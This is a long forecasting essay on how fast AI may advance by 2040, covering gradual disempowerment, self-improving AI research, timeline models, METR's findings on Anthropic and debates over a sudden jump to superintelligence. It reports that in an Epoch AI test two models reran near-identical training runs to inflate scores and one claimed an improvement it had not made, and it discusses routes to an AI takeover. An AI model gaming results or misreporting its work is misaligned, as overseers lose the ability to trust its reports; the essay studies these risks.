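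In his July keynote speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he doesn't believe that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a June essay on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't, and an August essay on why agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

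The exception for self-improvement is large because AI already contributes so much to its own development. Without self-improvement, agents would probably speed up diffusion a great deal inside companies and much less outside them. They can rewrite a firm's software overnight, but they can't shorten a parliament's term, hurry a court or make patients trust a machine with their surgery. These delays protect human influence most in government, which is also where losing it would matter most.

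The disagreement is about oversight as well as speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would leave people and organisations in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI's work will become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee, and that anyone who insists on overseeing it will fall behind. If that is right, slow diffusion only postpones the loss of control, whereas people might stay in control even with rapid diffusion if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

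### When could people no longer take control back?

A city might let AI decide who receives housing benefit. If the results are bad, a court can order the city to stop, and officials who remember the old system can run it again. Ten years later those officials may have retired, and the city could still reverse the change by training new officials, but this would be slow and expensive. The loss of control becomes nearly irreversible only if AI also carries out the court's orders, commands the police and runs the services that everyone needs to survive, because people then can't enforce a decision against it or manage without it.

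A better test of whether people still have control is therefore whether they could make the system stop, and survive the consequences, if it refused to change. Elections and a feeling of freedom are poor evidence of this. Past tyrants always depended on their subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even totalitarian states needed people to staff their security forces, and that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had needed an educated population. The many past recoveries from tyranny are weaker evidence about a future in which rulers need neither human security forces nor an educated population.

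For the loss of control to be permanent by 2040, AI would have to replace soldiers, technicians and power station workers as well as office staff, or a small group of loyal people would have to fill those jobs. Control would also have to be lost nearly everywhere. Forecasters also give odds for democratic backsliding in several countries, but other countries could still help to reverse that. All of this seems unlikely to happen within thirteen years unless AI progress speeds up sharply. Duvenaud himself expects cheap goods and better services at first, and perhaps a long period when things are more or less all right, before people and machines compete for scarce resources.

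A partial loss of control by 2040 is much more likely, and it could also make a later AI takeover easier. Duvenaud thinks the most probable future is one where gradual disempowerment gets partway and then alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. An AI that already ran much of the economy and advised most ministers would face far less resistance than one that first had to break in.

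## How much more capable could language-model systems become by 2040?

Current systems would probably lose a contest with people trying to stop them. We can infer little from this about the systems of 2035, and much of the uncertainty comes from AI's growing role in building its successors.

### How AI speeds up AI research

AI companies employ people to think of better training methods, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. If a company's models take over some of this work, its next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

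The loop can also weaken and stop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A shortage of chips for experiments can limit the second stage, and the third can slow because people tend to find the easy improvements first.

How fast AI improves depends heavily on the details, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each time AI becomes twice as good, it supplies four times as much research labour, but because the number of chips is fixed, research goes only twice as fast. If each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three quarters as long. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9, the one after that just under 7, and so on, so that infinitely many would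 fit into four years. In reality something would stop the series, but perhaps only after AI had become far better than people at everything.

If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does more and more of the work.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate over an intelligence explosion relies on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise. They recommend experiments as the best way to improve both.

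### The AI Futures Project's simple model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) offered a simple way to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code.

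The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

months needed = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

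His rough lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04, the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found in a METR study. METR considered these figures too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the uplift minus one has to grow from 0.04 to 19. This takes almost nine doublings, or about 44 months, which gives a date of April 2030.

The table below extends the calculation. The 3.5-month doubling time and the uplift of 4 both come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, while the ten-month doubling time is an arbitrary slow case.

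| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 | January 2034 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

All these dates fall well before 2040. With a starting uplift of 2, the Automated Coder would arrive after 2039 only if the doubling time were more than three years. Errors in the starting point therefore matter less for this period than the assumption that growth continues, which can't be tested with the model.

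The survey data also deserve some suspicion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff were answering and how long they spent on it. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Lifland and his co-authors reply that a constant bias would affect the level of uplift much more than its rate of growth, which is right as long as the bias hasn't been growing.

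The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. Someone who expects a slowdown should expect later dates. Even assuming no slowdown, Brendan Halstead thought the full model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

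In August the group judged that events were running at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace of "AI 2027". It was more alarmed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody substantially slowed development. Such a system is, roughly, one good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of their scenario. This is compatible with the August figure because that figure averaged many predictions, while the November one concerns a single measure.

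These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he still gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Such frequent changes suggest the latest dates may move again, though revising a forecast is better than ignoring new evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes AI risk seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

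### How strong is the evidence from Anthropic?

The November forecasts changed because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

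Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 estimate may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration at Anthropic did not happen.

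Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged other reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of this. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. If there is such a roadmap, this is a sensible reason for the redactions, but everyone else still has to rely on METR's judgement.

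If the twofold figure is right, individual researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in several steps:

1. Progress comes from growing computing power and from better methods. If each contributes half and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
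2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain guess is a factor of about 10.

This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

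A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests a smaller speedup. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with the agents are worth ten without them, a factor of about 1.7. This could be an underestimate, since the researchers may have been reluctant to give up colleagues or assumed they could keep using older agents. Even so, anyone who believed agents made the whole team ten times as fast should have been willing to give up far more than 40% of it.

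Doubting AI's contribution is less reassuring than it seems, because if Anthropic's progress really has doubled without much help from AI, then something else has made progress easier. Davidson notes that people who reject one explanation have to put more weight on the other. Anyone who rejects both has to doubt the acceleration itself, which the range of 1.1 to 2.9 allows but does not favour.

### Which parts of research can AI do alone?

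Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

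If Claude completed that 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold acceleration therefore has to come largely from Claude helping with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them.

In Mowshowitz's account of the METR report, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures, which rose from 1% to 26% in six months, to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That is possible, but the first quarter of the work is presumably the easiest to automate, and the last few tasks could hold up everything else.

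Research ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher credited the agent with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named, though one interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

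*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. It compared their work with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper, and neither had internet access.

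Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, though the model claimed one.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote in their records that this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper still fell short, so they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

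In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A related essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that benchmarks are misleading because they cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

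Both tests were small, one covering a single technique and the other two questions, and stronger models have come out since Epoch chose its models. Still, the results fit the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI better than the headlines suggest. Companies can double their speed by having people choose the ideas and reject the bad results while agents do most of the work in between. The tests count against the further claim that today's models could keep the loop going without those people, especially if a model that inflates its own results had to judge its successor.

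### Computing power, data and diminishing returns

Thorstad has several objections to the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI able to improve itself would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. The most important is that research tends to get harder as a field advances. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research may also get harder, as in the invented case where doublings take longer and longer.

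Chips also show the limits of this objection. They kept improving at a fairly steady rate for decades because the number of researchers grew enough to compensate. A company that can copy its AI researchers could expand its research staff much faster than the chip industry ever did.

Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process can limit the speed of the whole. In AI research, that part is probably experiments. Ten times as many researchers can propose ten times as many ideas, but they still have to test them on a limited supply of chips. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out the strongest version of this objection, because Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed without faster growth in computing power. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. The benefits of some methods may also appear only in very large training runs, which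 would make those methods hard to discover in small ones.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times as more information came in. Even if no bottleneck appears through 2027, one could in the 2030s. By then, companies would be competing for far more electricity and chips, and factories and power stations take years to build.

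Data limits are likely to vary by subject. The supply of human-written text is limited, but AI can practise mathematics and programming almost without limit because a computer can mark the answers. A computer can't mark a decision about which project a company should cancel. Eli Lifland expects that taking data into account would push his forecasts back a little, at least where AI-generated data are hard to rely on. This kind of shortage would slow AI most in the areas where it is already weakest.

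Finally, Thorstad points to physical limits on how small and efficient components can become, and to evidence that steady improvement in areas such as chess has required exponentially more computing power. These are good reasons to reject endless growth, but they don't show that the limit is near human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, so it would be surprising if it were the best that physics allows.

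Thorstad's objections are stronger against an intelligence explosion than against dangerous AI before 2040. Davidson is unsure whether an explosion would happen, but expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further. At twice the pre-2025 pace, the thirteen years to the end of 2039 would bring 26 years' worth of progress. If diminishing returns halved that, there would still be 13 years' worth, more than three times the time since GPT-4's release.

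### Do language models have a ceiling?

More research will achieve little if LLMs are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that scaling up LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence.

One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. An LLM writes its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. If each step has an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 500-step answer comes out right less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes can't be fixed. Reasoning models can notice a mistake and try something else, and agents can run their code to see whether it works. If they corrected 99% of their mistakes, a 500-step answer would come out right about 95% of the time.

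LeCun also argues that text is too poor a source of knowledge. A small child learns from an enormous amount of sight and touch that objects fall and cups hold water, while a language model mostly learns what people have written about such things. He wants systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in the world. His argument applies more strongly to robots than to software. Designing a new training method or breaking into a network requires little knowledge of how objects feel, but running an economy without people would require a good deal of physical skill.

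The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples but fail unpredictably on others, and that reliable reasoning will also require explicit symbols and rules. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. Models of that time got worse at multiplication as the numbers grew longer, apparently because they were matching fragments of calculations they had seen instead of applying a general method.

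Researchers have also proved theorems about what these models can't do, but the theorems imply less than people often suppose. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, can solve only a limited class of problems if it has to answer without intermediate steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they also showed that with enough steps it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the technical standard for a reasonable time. This removes the supposed barrier by showing that suitable weights exist, though it doesn't show that training will find them.

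Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that any LLM must answer some questions falsely. Their proof goes through a list of all possible models and defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. The same reasoning applies to any computer program. If human thought is computable, it also applies to people, and the limit has not prevented them from running the world. A limit would matter here only if it lay below human ability, and no theorem has established one that does.

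### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the claim that LLMs only recombine what they have read, since an open problem has no known proof to copy. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The original version was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

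Alpöge guided the approach, so Claude did not prove the hypothesis alone. By his account, however, it left him far behind towards the end.

A proof of this length is hard to reconcile with the argument that small errors inevitably accumulate, because a single unrepaired mistake anywhere in those 17 million lines would have made the checker reject it.

Other results contradicted what experts had believed. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. A model inside Anthropic produced the original proof, which it could not have done by only repeating the opinions in its training data.

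According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It published solutions or progress on 372 of them, which would be many lifetimes of work for a human mathematician, but the model made no publishable progress on more than 90% of the problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

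Marcus could fairly reply that Lean is the kind of explicit, rule-based system he has been recommending. If so, he was right about how to make neural networks reliable, but that is no reason to worry less about LLM-centred systems, which include whatever tools their developers connect to them. The mathematical results refute the claim that such systems can't produce deep and original work. They don't show how well the systems will do in fields that have no equivalent of Lean. People also chose most of the problems, and it had been obvious for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

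### Learning on the job and open-ended judgement

A new employee is slow and makes mistakes at first, but after a year knows which colleague to ask and which parts of the software are risky to change. An LLM's weights normally stay the same while people use it. The model can keep notes, but it has to reread them each time, and much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down. METR's time horizons compare agents with capable newcomers, so a model can score very well on them and still lack the knowledge that an employee gains on the job.

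A company can work around this by giving a model longer notes, or by training the next version on records of what the last one did. Lessons learned this way would reach every copy at once, which no human workforce can manage. But it is hard to know which lessons to keep, because a project may look successful for months before it fails, and by then thousands of other decisions have contributed to the outcome.

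Judgement raises the same difficulty, because developers can only reward good judgement if they can recognise it. OpenAI's researchers complain that their agents lack "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running. Lifland and his co-authors mention contrary preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But those results covered tasks with verifiable answers, and the OpenAI researchers' complaint is mainly about tasks without them.

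Nothing suggests that this weakness is permanent. METR's staff have seen models' judgement improve over the past year, and thirteen years is a long time in this field. The weakness is already a less convincing reason for confidence, because critics used to say much the same about original mathematics. LLM-centred systems will probably surpass people at nearly all intellectual work with a checkable result well before 2040, perhaps before 2030. They are much less certain to surpass people at strategy, the ability a takeover would need most, because feedback comes late and opponents interfere.

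Even if LLMs reach a limit, they could help people look for something better. If they can't learn from experience as people do, they can still write the code and run the experiments for a new kind of system that can.

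## Could an obscure research line produce a sudden jump?

Several well-funded companies are trying to replace LLMs with something better. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects somebody to succeed eventually and thinks it could be a small group with a handful of chips. He thinks the new kind of AI could then go from a curiosity to superintelligence in two years or less, in a world that looked much like today's.

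### The rival lines

LeCun left Meta to develop world models, the predictive systems he prefers to LLMs, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, has raised $1 billion for similar work.

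The results so far are modest. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* describes a model of images and text, published by LeCun's group in December 2025, that only matched slightly larger models on visual tasks, though with about a third of the decoding work. In May 2026 LeCun and two colleagues proved under what conditions a related method recovers the real causes behind its input, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the method recovered the joint angles of a simulated robot arm almost perfectly when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the fit never rose above 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is a serious limitation, because animals and agents mostly see the world while pursuing goals.

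David Silver, who helped build the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, wants AI to learn from its own experience through reinforcement learning, instead of learning mainly from human text. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, as Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The best evidence for this approach still comes from games such as Go and StarCraft, where an AI can practise endlessly and always finds out who won.

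Work on algorithms modelled on the brain is scattered across neuroscience and AI. Byrnes says decades of research and billions of dollars have produced dozens of conflicting theories of how the brain's outer layer works, along with simulations that have no practical use. Hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbolic rules, which Marcus favours, have done far better. But the most impressive results of 2026 came from combining an LLM with the proof checker Lean, and LLM companies paid for much of that work, so it is hardly a rival to LLM research.

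The billion-dollar challengers are not obscure either. Ineffable, for example, will train its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's cloud, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Byrnes is worried about something much smaller than these challengers.

### Byrnes's argument

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a scenario that most AI safety researchers consider extremely unlikely or already refuted. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence.) Byrnes believes that LLMs will never become superintelligent, however much companies improve them, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay. His argument is about what will replace them:

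1. The human brain proves that a much better learning algorithm is possible. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, so Byrnes thinks it runs more or less the same algorithm throughout. The plan for a brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design has invented farming, science and computers.
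2. An AI with such an algorithm would need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train it to human level from nothing, with a thousandth of the computation that went into the LLMs of 2022.
3. Once such an AI did anything that looked relevant to AGI, only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate it from superintelligence. The "AI 2027" scenario allows millions of person-years for the same gap.
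4. The change would take 0 to 2 years. Byrnes doesn't rule out that a single training run would pass both points within a week.

Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. If people knew how to build a human-level AI, they could make it larger and faster, run a million copies, and let the copies share what they learned. None of this would require the AI to improve itself.

Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom to explain how his view differs from "AI 2027". In the formula, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. In "AI 2027", improvement is hard and gets harder, but AIs that do research increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once somebody has the right algorithm, so an ordinary amount of effort would be enough for rapid growth.

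He models the gap on AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It played against itself, searching ahead for better moves than its neural network first suggested. It then trained the network on those moves and the results of the games, and used the improved network to play the next ones. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it superhuman took very little more.

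LLMs, by contrast, reached a useful level quickly by imitating human text, and Byrnes thinks they then struggle to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work out almost everything for itself. He argues that anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from doing intellectual work that LLMs can't do, so the hard problems would be solved by the time it attracted attention.

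### Is there a simple algorithm left to find?

The brain is strong evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while an LLM trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. The brain is much weaker evidence that such an algorithm is simple, or that a few people could find it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who expects more gradual progress, points out in a comment on the essay that LLMs have a simple core too. A 30-page guide could explain it, but developing today's models still took years of research. He also thinks the brain looks far more complex than an LLM.

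Another commenter suggests that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations, which would easily fit into the genome. Evolution keeps changes that help at the time, so each one was probably useful without the later ones. Researchers might then find a few of them, build a weak but interesting AI, and need years to find the rest. Byrnes replies that an incomplete set would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the set was nearly complete. A third commenter supports him with the example of a steam engine. Inventors gradually improved on cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

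Whether that example helps Byrnes depends on how people find the algorithm. To copy the brain, they would have to know which of its parts matter, and Byrnes himself says nobody does. If they invent the algorithm instead, they are more like the early engineers, whose crude engines were already pumping water out of mines. Byrnes expects the 100,000 or so existing neuroscience papers to become very useful once somebody understands the brain in outline. That is plausible but hard to test in advance.

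Some readers doubt that the cortex holds a great secret. One quotes Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who has modeled a deeper brain region that helps select actions, thinks the cortex does roughly what an LLM does and that the missing ingredients are elsewhere in the brain. If so, the next advance might be an LLM with some additions, and LLM companies would be well placed to make it.

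Why has nobody found the algorithm yet, given how much money it would earn? Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have come years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points out that some things are just hard, even if they are not complicated, and mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

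The hypothesis went unproved for 167 years until a small project proved it in November 2026, which fits the pattern Byrnes has in mind. But the project relied on Claude, the kind of system he had classed with search engines and programming libraries as a helpful research tool.

### Would one graphics card be enough?

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². A gaming card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about six years, so the single card is best read as shorthand for "very little". Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common type of data-centre chip. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would finish in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he has in mind.

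His figure depends on contested opinions about how much computation the brain does. One commenter puts a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times his figure. Ten H100s would take almost a year to perform that many. The commenter estimates the cost at about $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 within five years. A university department could afford either sum, so an error of this size would hardly affect the argument.

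A more important objection is that the first version of a new algorithm is usually inefficient. Greenblatt expects early systems to need about 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts. That would cost around $200 million at 2025 prices, which Ineffable or AMI Labs could afford but a small group couldn't. He expects someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

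Byrnes thinks researchers would fix the worst inefficiencies while the algorithm still seemed irrelevant, because nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment that a few months of programming could shorten to weeks. That is true of people with only a few chips, but a company with 100,000 idle chips could speed up the experiment by using more of them instead, and there will be plenty of chips after the boom of the 2020s. The first impressive version seems more likely to run on a large cluster, even if a later one fitted on a desk.

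### How steep is the climb?

Christiano is the best-known defender of continuous progress. He expects AI to transform the world quickly, but with obvious signs beforehand. Specifically, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss.

His reasoning applies to any paradigm. When something is valuable, many people try to build it, and they sell poor versions before good ones. They also use every easy advantage early. If running an AI faster or making more copies helps a great deal, developers will do it while the AI is still below human level, to make up for its other weaknesses, so those advantages won't be left to produce a sudden jump later. Christiano has also written that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looks even less plausible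 than it used to, now that AI projects cost billions.

Byrnes answers that Christiano's reasoning can't explain away every ingredient. For progress to be slow, he argues, some obstacle would have to keep a brain-like AI that can already do impressive things from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests the inefficiency of early versions, which takes time to remove even when people understand the basic idea well.

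AlphaZero supports Byrnes less than it first appears to. Computers took many years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go, and Go programs became fairly strong by imitating human games before AlphaZero learned without such games. In Greenblatt's analysis of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, one version rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. This is less than a threefold increase in computation, but he thinks comparisons within one training run make progress look too fast.

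He estimates that a program would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman if developers chose the best network size for each level. He measures skill in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a player is from the average, and defines this gap as running from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median player. For AI more generally, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap of 5.5 standard deviations, crossing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

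Go is also unusually easy to learn through self-play. The rules are complete, the program can play millions of games at little cost, and losing does no harm. An AI learning to run a company or a laboratory has to wait for real results, and some mistakes are expensive. Byrnes could point out that people learn these things without millions of attempts, and that he expects AI to gain the same ability. But AlphaZero didn't have that ability, so we can't infer from its progress how quickly an AI that did would improve.

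Greenblatt's other main objection is that developers can mix methods. They could start a brain-like system from an LLM or also train it on human text, which would make it useful sooner and its improvement more gradual. Byrnes thinks this would make the system worse, because pure imitation teaches it to repeat a puzzling statement, where a thoughtful person would ask what the statement means. He argues that a mixture would probably be no better than an LLM, and his claim concerns only what happens after an AI surpasses LLMs. This reply dismisses the objection too quickly, because Greenblatt asks only whether the new system could make some use of human data, and engineers who stood to earn billions would surely try.

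In the same exchange, Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were good but worse than the best human players. Greenblatt notes that this comparison suggests a different future from the one in the essay. In that future, LLMs would first do a large part of human work, and then a new paradigm would overtake the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources.

Greenblatt gives about 3% to a version of the basement scenario in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. Byrnes's range for that transition extends to two years, so the 3% isn't an estimate of his whole claim. Greenblatt gives about 10% to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to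 one happening at any point before extreme superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

### What the history of LLMs suggests

If new methods show their value only in very large training runs, a small group is unlikely to discover that it has a good one. There is some evidence that this has often been true of past methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the paper estimated that other innovations accounted for less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

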